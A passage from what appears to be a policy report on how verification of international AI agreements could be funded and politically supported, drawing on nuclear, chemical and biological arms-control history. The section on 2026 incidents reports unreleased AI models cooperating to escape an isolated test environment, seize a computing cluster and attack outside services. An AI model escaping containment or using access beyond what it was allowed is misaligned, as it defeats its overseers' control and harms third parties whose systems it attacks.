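**Legal powers sometimes moved faster than budgets and sometimes slower.** They moved faster after Iraq, when the Board could approve many changes under agreements already in force. But the Additional Protocol needed each country's consent, and by 2005 about 120 of the 189 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, had not brought it into force. GAO lists the cost of implementing it among the obstacles. After September 2001, governments paid into the fund within a year, but the stronger convention took almost 15 years to enter into force. New powers can arrive quickly if an existing body can grant them, but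 slowly if every state has to ratify a new text.

**Support lasted longer in regular budgets.** Voluntary contributions to IAEA safeguards fell by almost half between 1997 and 1998 and recovered by 2001. The United States provided an average of 83% of the voluntary cash from 1998 to 2004. A 2004 review of the agency's analytical laboratory found that some instruments had been out of use for up to a year because spare parts depended on voluntary money.

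The 2003 increase was more durable because later negotiations started from the higher budget. But a crisis can raise the budget once without changing how members negotiate the next one, and members did not become much more generous after 2003. In 2009, ElBaradei asked for an 11% increase and received 5.4%, half of which only covered inflation (Crail, 2009, *IAEA Budget Gets Modest Boost*).

### AI incidents in 2026

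In July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of the isolated environment where the company was running them. According to IFP, they took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less complex incidents.

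On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already informed the US government. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

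Neither event fits Birkland's definition very well. The July attacks did limited damage, and outsiders learned of them largely because the companies involved disclosed them. The cryptographic weaknesses had caused no known harm, and the US government knew of them before the public did. The closest precedent is probably Iraq in 1991, when the alarm also came from discovering what existing controls had failed to prevent or detect.

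Government action around the time of these events fell into three groups.

- **Domestic oversight.** Since 2 August the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. In the United States, a June executive order had already called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to the most advanced models.
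- **Protection of computer networks.** On 2 December, three days before the companies' joint statement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer cryptographic standards, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was genuine.
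- **Export controls and diplomacy.** The United States tightened its chip restrictions on China in November, two months after the two countries had agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel.

As the governments have described them, none of these measures pays for international verification, but they show where existing institutions could act. The Commission had a law and the power to investigate, and the National Security Agency was already responsible for protecting sensitive networks, whereas there is no international AI inspectorate that could request more funding.

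The order of events is also weak evidence of what caused them. The American executive order came before the July incidents, and EU legislators had set the August date in 2024. The planned EU investigations are more clearly connected to the incidents, since both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The US-China dialogue is harder to judge. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported before the September summit that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. But the two presidents had already met in May, and concern about such risks was also growing for other reasons.

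In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP followed in August with proposals that include:

- a consortium of government and industry to build and test verification technology
- shared hardware on which researchers can test their devices
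- a data centre designed to be fully verifiable
- preparations for verification through the US-China dialogue
- cooperation on verification among countries with national AI institutes.

These are the kind of ready-made proposals that Kingdon's theory requires. IFP chose measures that would be useful even if the risks turned out to be small, which should make them easier to defend once alarm fades. They compete with other responses to the same events. IFP fears that public pressure could lead to a broad ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research without helping one country check another.

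AI verification still has no international sponsor. The nuclear precedent suggests that one could start with little money. The first two pledges after September 2001 came to $2.4 million, which would buy the materials for edge taps at two large AI data centres, at Cankaya's figure of $885,000 per centre. But those donors could give their money to the IAEA, which had staff, a plan and a bank account. A government wanting to fund AI verification would have to choose a national institute or a research group, or set up a new fund.

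It is also too early to conclude that the incidents will produce no money for verification. Only five months have passed since July, and Birkland's two-year period for observing an event's effects runs until mid-2028.

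## Which legislators, agencies and companies back verification, and which resist

A treaty can fail in a country even when it is worth more than it costs, because the benefits are spread across the population while the costs fall on a few companies. In the earlier illustration, a treaty that cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by one percentage point was worth $10 billion a year. Divided among 340 million Americans, that is about $29 each, too little for most people to write to a senator about. If verification cost the owner of a $1 billion data centre $12.5 million a year in lost output, a company with 20 such sites would lose $250 million a year and could afford to lobby hard against the treaty.

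The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Government agencies can be in the same position as companies. An intelligence service that must let foreigners into its buildings bears a burden that the public never sees, and its director can object before the government makes a proposal.

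This suggests that verification should nearly always lose, yet some senators and whole industries have pushed for it. They usually had something to gain.

### What senators asked for in return

Two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the United States can ratify a treaty, so 34 opponents can block one. Undecided senators therefore have a lot of leverage, and they have often used it to bargain over verification.

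| Treaty | Senate vote | Role of verification |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 93–5 | Debate delayed until the Soviet Union clarified inspection rules |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1990 | 98–0 | Approved 16 years after signature, with a new protocol on measuring tests |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | Approved with the chemical industry's support |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1999 | 48–51 | Rejected, partly over doubts about detecting small tests |
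| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | Return of inspectors to Russia was a main argument in favour |

In May 1988, Senate leaders postponed debate on the INF Treaty after American and Soviet officials disagreed about what inspectors could examine. The two foreign ministers settled the dispute in Geneva within days, clearing up ambiguities before the first inspectors arrived, and the Senate approved the treaty later that month. The Senate Intelligence Committee also pressed for more reconnaissance satellites, mainly with the future START treaty in mind.

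Winning votes for New START cost much more, and most of the money had nothing to do with verification. The previous treaty had expired in December 2009, ending American inspections in Russia, and supporters argued that only a new treaty would restore them. Republicans led by Senator Jon Kyl wanted more money for American nuclear weapons laboratories and factories. The Obama administration already planned to spend about $80 billion on them over ten years. In November 2010, while seeking votes for the treaty, it added about $4.1 billion over five years. That addition was roughly ten times the yearly cost of verifying START, as estimated in 1992 and adjusted for inflation.

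The Senate also required the president to certify every year that American satellites and the treaty's inspections could together monitor Russian compliance. Despite the bargain, Kyl voted against the treaty, and Congress gave the weapons programme less money for 2012 than the administration had requested.

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which had no bargain of this kind behind it. Opponents argued that a country could muffle a small explosion in a large underground cavity, and the monitoring network was still unfinished. They also doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without tests, and the directors of the weapons laboratories would not guarantee it. The Senate voted less than two weeks after agreeing to hold a vote, which left little time to win over doubters. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that unrestricted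 testing would be more dangerous to the United States than secret testing under a ban.

A president could avoid the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty by making an AI agreement a political commitment, as Obama did with the 2015 Iran deal. The next president left that deal in 2018. Senate consent does not guarantee that an agreement will last either, since the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019.

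### Why both sides demand more verification

Politicians may demand stricter verification whether they support a treaty or oppose it, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The Politics of Verification* (1999). Supporters hope that stricter checks will reassure doubters. Opponents can ask for checks that the other country will refuse, or set a standard that no system could meet. Undecided politicians can put off a decision by calling for more verification.

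These groups can form a coalition, but it tends to split once negotiators have to decide how much verification is enough, such as how many inspections to require or what margin of error to accept.

The demand for on-site measurement, which Krass considered militarily unimportant, helped delay American ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for 16 years. But the new verification protocol also helped produce a unanimous vote. One way to judge such a demand is to see whether the person making it will say how much verification would be enough.

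### Chemical makers and drug companies

The American chemical industry's trade association advised negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention for years, even though the treaty sends foreign inspectors into private plants. Companies took part in trial inspections, and the industry helped design the rules on confidential information and on limiting what inspectors could see.

The companies supported the convention partly to distance their products from poison gas and partly to protect their exports. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. By Krass's account, inspections might cost them $5 million a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the export estimate counts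 sales, not profits.

Even with this support, Congress weakened the inspections. The law it passed in 1998 to implement the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis.

Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The American drug industry objected above all to routine visits. A microbe can be the basis of a valuable product, and a competitor could learn a lot from a small sample or a look at the production process.

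Inspectors would also have learned less about weapons at drug companies' sites than they do at chemical plants. Chemical weapons programmes generally need large quantities of known substances, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a single vial using the same equipment that makes vaccines. Inspections would therefore have exposed drug companies more while producing weaker evidence. Drug companies also had no export market at risk comparable to the one chemical makers feared losing.

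In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would put national security and business secrets at risk without catching cheats. The drug companies' influence is hard to separate from the government's own interests. In September, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, which the protocol might have exposed.

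Later that month, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died. The attack drew attention to exactly the danger that the protocol addressed, but it did not change the administration's mind. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and its spending on domestic biodefence rose sharply. The FBI later concluded that an American army scientist had sent the letters, so inspections abroad would probably not have stopped them.

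AI developers, like drug companies, own secrets that a visitor could take, especially training methods, but their large data centres contain equipment that inspectors can count, as chemical plants do. An AI agreement could copy the commercial incentive in the Chemical Weapons Convention by restricting sales of advanced chips to countries that refuse inspections.

### AI developers want checks on their rivals

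The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,324 signatures a few days after it appeared, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. Nolan (2026) also lists Meta's chief scientist and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

The signatories asked for tools that could slow AI development later, and did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one, with support from a third party.

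Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the companies want help because each might prefer that all of them slow down, but would lose ground to the others by slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the July security breach that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Experts cited by Nolan say the companies want neutral, government-backed checks that would hold all of them to the same rules.

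Verification therefore directly benefits an AI developer, because it can show that competitors are slowing down too. This makes AI developers less likely to resist than Olson's argument suggests. Signing a letter takes little effort, so it does not show how much inconvenience they would accept. IFP points out that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims, and that "pacing" could mean many different policies.

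**Anthropic's proposals** are more specific. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined American legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in companies, with access similar to an employee's
- speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing of the most advanced development.

Amodei had earlier called for coordinating with China on safety while continuing export controls. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be first to build the most powerful systems.

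Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

**OpenAI's proposals** came out on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each further step. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Companies might learn to game it, so a limit based on perplexity would probably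 need outside testers.

Accepting an evaluator who works with an American company's consent is a much smaller concession than accepting an inspector from a rival state. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that Amodei relies too little on international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate a deal.

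Gallagher's argument fits this disagreement well. People who want a pause, people who reject one and people who want to keep the option open can all support better verification tools, but some will probably withdraw their support once a government proposes a specific cap and an inspector to check it.

Suspicion of the companies' motives could also weaken the coalition. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Smaller competitors would have reason to worry about a verification scheme that only the largest companies could afford.

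### Chip makers, cloud companies and agencies

Chip makers benefit less from verification than AI developers do. They would have to build and support monitoring devices, and customers might choose chips without them. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on its blog that chips should not contain kill switches or back doors, because attackers could exploit them. In December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could show which country its chips were in. The company was apparently more willing to offer optional tracking than to accept government-imposed controls.

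Cloud companies already keep records on their customers. In *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft proposed that operators of powerful AI data centres should know who their customers are, and it supported licensing those data centres. These are domestic rules, and cloud companies would find it harder to let foreign inspectors examine customers' workloads, because they sell confidentiality along with computing power.

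Chip sellers and chip buyers can also have conflicting interests. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported a bill to give American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips, and that Nvidia opposed it. A verification treaty that slowed chip sales could divide sellers and buyers in a similar way.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the clearest reason of any American agency to support verification, because IFP wants it to have a much larger budget and to lead the technical work with industry. Intelligence agencies would learn about Chinese data centres but would have to protect their own from inspectors. Defence agencies face the same trade-off, as they did when the INF talks considered inspections of any site at any time.

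The White House currently prefers voluntary measures. In September 2026, the leaders of six large American AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite the agreements at the Washington summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

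### What Americans tell pollsters

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 86% of American adults said companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68% of voters supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

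Neither result is about an international agreement. The closest question is in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked 1,202 adults whether the United States should work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Overall, 74% were in favour, down from 81% in 2024. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

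Respondents first read arguments for and against the treaty, and between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing. Many therefore backed the treaty despite seeing merit in the case against it. But the sample came from opt-in online panels, and the briefing gave respondents more information than most voters have. A ban on weapons that fire without human control is also easier to support than limits on commercial AI.

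People are more divided when questions mention China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk.

In a survey by the conservative America's New Majority Project, 66% of respondents initially preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After they considered the possibility of China becoming the world leader, the figures were 50% and 33%. 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, though the question named the party rather than the country, which may have made distrust more likely. The project's summary doesn't give a date or sample size.

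People who distrust China may still support verification, since inspectors are more useful when trust is low. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that Americans considered US dominance in AI very important but still preferred oversight by several countries or by public-private partnerships. A separate RAND report, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, states that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least six out of ten, and 37% rated it ten.

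The public's priorities do not seem to match the White House's very closely. In an October poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump has resisted a slowdown because of that competition.

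A senator should be careful about treating these results as support for a treaty. Inspection rights are usually mutual, so an agreement that let Americans inspect Chinese data centres would probably let Chinese inspectors into American ones. Support for "independent standards" is weak evidence of how voters would react to that.

### The case against an agreement with China

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would largely obey a treaty because courts could enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They also argue that a slowdown would help China catch up, since it is behind in advanced models and chips.

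They also think that treating AI like a weapon that inspectors can count is a "category error". The same model could write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help design a protein in the evening, and no inspector would see a change in inventory. They conclude that effective verification is almost impossible against a hostile government. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper containing this second argument.)

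Their alternative is to deny China what it needs to build advanced AI, including chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and skilled workers. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in these could last five to ten years.

Supporters of an agreement do not have to assume that China is honest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and makes verification central because the two countries do not trust each other. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners use them, to enforce limits on the size of training runs. To cheat, the Chinese government would have to hide many chips or disguise their use.

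Export controls, the sceptics' own policy, have a similar problem, since they work only if officials can find out where chips go and who uses them. Dodge and Hochberg describe current enforcement as leaky, citing a fraud case in Singapore over the destination of AI servers and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Smuggled chips would also undermine a treaty, so better tracking would help with either policy.

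Their historical examples support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles, but they write that other governments knew and lacked the will to respond. More inspectors would not have solved that problem. Export controls also depend on governments being willing to punish violations.

The Soviet record on arms control is mixed. In one of its worst violations, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme under a convention that had no inspections. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched it destroy its missiles. The United States later accused Russia of violating that treaty with a new cruise missile, which it said Russia had begun testing in the late 2000s, several years after inspections ended. These cases give good reason to distrust promises, but they also suggest that inspections made cheating harder.

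The legal difference between China and the United States is a stronger objection. An agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on human inspectors and informants, and a Chinese engineer who reported a violation would probably run a much greater risk than an American one. Whistleblowers could therefore expose more American violations than Chinese ones. Chip counts and sensors would have to compensate for this, and the sensors still need development.

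Dodge and Hochberg also have a point that if the United States has a valuable lead, a freeze gives up some of it. But Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is not long to solve difficult safety problems. IFP wants stronger chip controls partly to give the United States more leverage in managing the risks. On that view, the United States can bargain with a temporary advantage in chips, and its position is stronger before that advantage disappears.

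### Chinese views

Chinese officials support international AI governance in general but have said much less about inspections. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg interpret this as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour. The proposal shows that Beijing wants a role in setting rules, but not that it would agree to open its data centres to inspectors.

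China's conduct under other treaties is more informative. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has accepted routine international inspections of its chemical plants. It also officially supports new talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention and blames the United States for blocking them. China risks little by taking this position while the United States remains opposed, so it is weak evidence of what China would accept in an agreement.

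In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Beijing seems more likely to accept an international inspectorate with equal rights for both sides than monitoring that the United States controls. Devices that both countries' engineers can examine would address part of this concern.

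The Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong co-wrote a paper on verification with other Chinese and Western researchers (Shih et al., November 2026). They argue that verification could widen cooperation on cross-border risks by making each country more confident that the other is keeping its commitments. Their approach starts by turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims.

The paper does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and it says that practical arrangements will require discussions with public authorities and industry. Those discussions could be difficult in China for some of the same reasons as in the United States. Chinese ministries, companies and military units may have things they would rather not show to foreigners or to their own leaders, as Soviet generals did during the INF talks.

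## Paying for verification research before there is a treaty

Governments can stay deadlocked over an agreement for years and then settle it in days. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958 when their representatives met in Moscow on 15 July 1963. Ten days later they initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But Scher and Thiergart expect most methods for verifying AI agreements to need years of research, so a government that wants them ready for a negotiation has to pay for that research before it knows whether there will be one.

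### A break-even calculation

Suppose a government spends $200 million a year for three years, or $600 million in total. It sees a 10% chance of a serious opening for negotiations. If the opening comes, it sees a 20% chance that the research will make the difference between an agreement and a failure. The programme then has a 2% chance of producing an agreement that would not otherwise exist, and it breaks even if that agreement is worth

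$600 million ÷ (0.10 × 0.20) = $30 billion

to the government that paid. The treaty in the earlier illustration, worth $10 billion a year, would justify the research if it lasted three years.

The 20% chance that the research decides the outcome is the hardest of these figures to defend. Governments might reach an agreement without new tools by accepting intrusive inspections, or they might fail for reasons that no tool could fix. If the chance is only 5%, the agreement must be worth $120 billion to justify the research.

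The calculation also assumes that the tools will be ready whenever the opening comes. If the opening is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years and lasts only months, it matters a great deal when the research starts.

| Start of the three-year programme | Years in which the tools would be ready | Break-even value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 7 of 10 | $43 billion |
| In three years | 4 of 10 | $75 billion |
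| When the opening comes | None | No value is high enough |

Even verification research that starts immediately may be late for AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a three-year programme that began in early 2027 would finish almost two years after that. This timing favours projects that produce something usable in their first year over those that deliver only at the end.

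The break-even value could be lower because a funder can stop early. If there is an even chance that the first year shows the approach will not work, expected spending falls to $400 million and the break-even value falls from $30 billion to $20 billion, assuming that the 20% already allows for such failures. The research may also be useful without a treaty, which would lower the break-even value further. IFP suggests that AI companies could use the same tools to prove to each other that they had not trained their models on dangerous virology data.

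### Project Vela

IFP wants the US defence research agency DARPA to follow the example of Project Vela, which it describes as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty. Vela began almost four years before that treaty, so it is a better precedent for funding research before a treaty than IFP's description suggests.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a nuclear test ban. They concluded that 160 to 170 posts on land and some ships could identify most underground explosions above about five kilotons. American tests that autumn produced weaker seismic signals than the scientists had assumed, which meant more explosions could be mistaken for earthquakes. When the United States presented the new data, Soviet negotiators suspected it of looking for an excuse to back out.

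The White House asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner for advice. The panel described seismology as a neglected field and recommended a large programme of basic research. In September 1959 the Defense Department gave the work to DARPA, then called ARPA. Vela had three parts:

- Vela Uniform studied how to detect underground explosions
- Vela Sierra looked for ways to detect explosions in space from the ground
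- Vela Hotel developed satellites to detect them from orbit.

Vela Uniform cost roughly $250 million between 1960 and the early 1970s, not counting the satellites. That averages about $200 million a year in today's money, the same as in the break-even example. American funding for seismology rose about thirtyfold within a few years.

Much of the work was basic. Earthquake observatories had used different instruments, which made their records hard to compare, so Vela Uniform equipped about 120 stations in some 60 countries with identical ones. It also built an array of 525 seismometers in Montana. Geologists later used the stations' earthquake records to help establish the theory of plate tectonics.

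The programme also studied how a country could hide a nuclear test. In 1964 it exploded a 5.3-kiloton nuclear device in a Mississippi salt dome, and two years later it exploded a much smaller one in the cavity left by the first. The cavity muffled the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. Opponents of the comprehensive test ban were still arguing in the Senate in 1999 that countries could hide tests this way. Research can therefore supply evidence against a treaty as well as for it, but a government is better off finding a loophole before it signs.

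The first two Vela satellites reached orbit on 17 October 1963, a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect. They and their successors monitored for nuclear explosions for the next two decades. In 1967 they also recorded previously unknown bursts of gamma rays from deep space. In September 1979 an ageing Vela satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over the far southern seas. A White House panel decided that it was probably not a bomb, but other government scientists disagreed. After twenty years of research, the United States had a working detector, but officials still had to decide how much doubt to accept.

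Vela's effect on diplomacy is less clear than its effect on science. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, most of which the United States could already monitor fairly well. It left out underground tests, the subject of Vela Uniform. Governments did not sign a ban on those until 1996, so a funder in 1960 who expected a quick diplomatic result would have been disappointed.

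### The Group of Scientific Experts

Other countries hosted Vela's seismographs, but the United States designed and paid for the programme. The monitoring network for the 1996 treaty had a more international origin. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a system for exchanging seismic data. Governments nominated the members, who included Americans and Soviets.

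The group's mandate did not allow it to judge whether its system would be good enough to verify a test ban. Governments disagreed on that question, and leaving it out helped the scientists keep meeting in the early 1980s, after talks on a comprehensive ban had broken down.

They also tested their designs. In late 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements from 75 stations. A second exercise in 1991 added the full recordings of ground movement, which let analysts in different countries examine the same event for themselves. A third began in January 1995, with a prototype data centre near Washington.

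By then diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating the comprehensive nuclear test ban for a year. They finished in 1996, after about two and a half years, and could build on two decades of work on the seismic network. Seismic stations make up 170 of the 337 facilities in today's monitoring system, and the centre now in Vienna developed from the prototype. The group did not need a large central budget because governments paid their own experts and ran their own stations.

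Other preparations were never used. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design, but they never concluded the agreement under which it would have been used. Such projects are less well known than the test ban network, so the famous cases probably make early research look more successful than it usually is.

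### What the Institute for Progress wants to fund

AI verification is a small field today, as seismology was before Vela. IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on its technical side. If each cost about $456,000 a year, the figure implied by IFP's budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the field would cost about $23 million a year. A programme with $200 million a year could not spend it all on researchers at first, because too few exist.

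No organisation is currently responsible for making sure verification tools are ready in time. IFP's main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by the Center and industry, which would decide what the tools must verify and by when. It would then give grants to technical teams and track their progress. Philanthropists could set it up alone, but IFP expects government involvement to be crucial because AI companies may not cooperate closely without it and officials know what an international agreement would need to verify.

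The consortium would also arrange shared test hardware, which individual teams can rarely afford, and offer prizes. The simpler prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as identifying the kind of work a data centre is doing from its power use and temperature. Early evidence suggests that this may be easy when nobody is trying to hide anything, so IFP would reward only methods that resist tampering. Another possible prize is for cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, which is possible today but far too slow for large models. ZPrize, an earlier industry competition, paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs of this type, and average speeds improved between 2.3 and 11.3 times, depending on the category.

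A more ambitious contest would imitate a treaty. Each team would receive a small cluster of AI chips and sign mock agreements with the others, such as an agreement to run existing models but not train new ones. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP concedes that no competition can reproduce what a major intelligence service would do to defeat a real treaty, and it wants American intelligence agencies to attack the designs as well.

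The next step would be a pilot data centre to test whether the separate devices work together at a reasonable cost. IFP gives no price for this pilot, but quotes RAND's estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a different one, a data centre secure enough to protect model weights from foreign spies. IFP would keep the two pilots separate because verification devices may give attackers more ways in.

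Alongside the consortium, DARPA would build complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying science. The foundation has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for a programme of independent research organisations, so some of that money could go to verification research without a new vote in Congress.

The proposed $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would fund the whole agency, which mostly does work other than verification. IFP calls that amount a minimum, and the America First Policy Institute has recommended $50 million to $100 million. A rough budget for the verification work alone might include 100 researchers for three years ($137 million), a test cluster and a pilot data centre at an assumed $50 million each, and $10 million in prizes. That comes to about $250 million. With the same 2% chance of success, the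 agreement would have to be worth about $12 billion to justify the spending.

### The initiative in the House spending bill

The US House of Representatives has come closest to committing public money specifically to verifying AI agreements. Its Appropriations Committee included an AI initiative in its plans for the State Department's 2027 budget. According to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities*, the committee wants to support work on "geopolitical strategies and verification frameworks" concerning "advanced AI development by foreign adversaries". It wants this work to lead to "verification approaches for potential international agreements".

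The Star mentions no sum. The money would most likely come from a line of $871.6 million for the State Department's policy bureaus in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8595* (2026), which covers arms control among many other subjects. The wording is also typical of the reports that committees publish with their bills. If it appears only in such a report, the State Department would be expected to follow it but would not have the same legal obligation as under the bill itself.

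The House passed the bill on 15 July by 217 to 209, Legis1 reports. The Trump administration supported moving it forward but had reservations, including about provisions that touch on the president's authority over diplomacy. None of the objections Legis1 describes concerns AI.

The Senate had not yet acted on the bill by mid-October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. Congress could then pass the bill, fold it into a larger package or extend the stopgap. An extension would probably delay the initiative, because stopgap laws normally bar agencies from starting new activities.

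The same committee provided $10 million in 2026 for the US standards institute to evaluate Chinese AI models and estimate how far they trail American ones. The 2027 plans also call for a State Department report on China's AI, including its progress towards systems that improve themselves. The evaluations and the report would help the United States judge a rival's abilities, but they would not show whether the rival was keeping an agreement.

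### Other funders

Britain publicly funds research related to verification, though the money is not clearly intended for that purpose. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million from several partners, for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British counterpart of DARPA, runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, co-wrote the FlexHEG proposal for tamper-proof chip enclosures. Some of this research could eventually help inspectors, but it would be badly misleading to count the full £74 million as funding for treaty verification.

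China appears to have no public budget for verifying AI agreements. Chinese scholars were involved in Shih and colleagues' paper, but that does not show what Beijing is spending. Military and intelligence agencies in both countries may be paying for secret work on monitoring each other's data centres.

Philanthropists probably fund much of the openly published research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has held a grant round for FlexHEG devices, and Longview Philanthropy has invited proposals for verification hardware. MIRI also depends on donations. Donors can act faster than Congress, but they cannot tell researchers what a government would accept in a negotiation.

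Commercial investors have little reason to fund verification research because the main customer would be an inspectorate that does not exist. IFP considers the technology too far from the market for industry to develop alone.

### Surveillance, mistrust and delay

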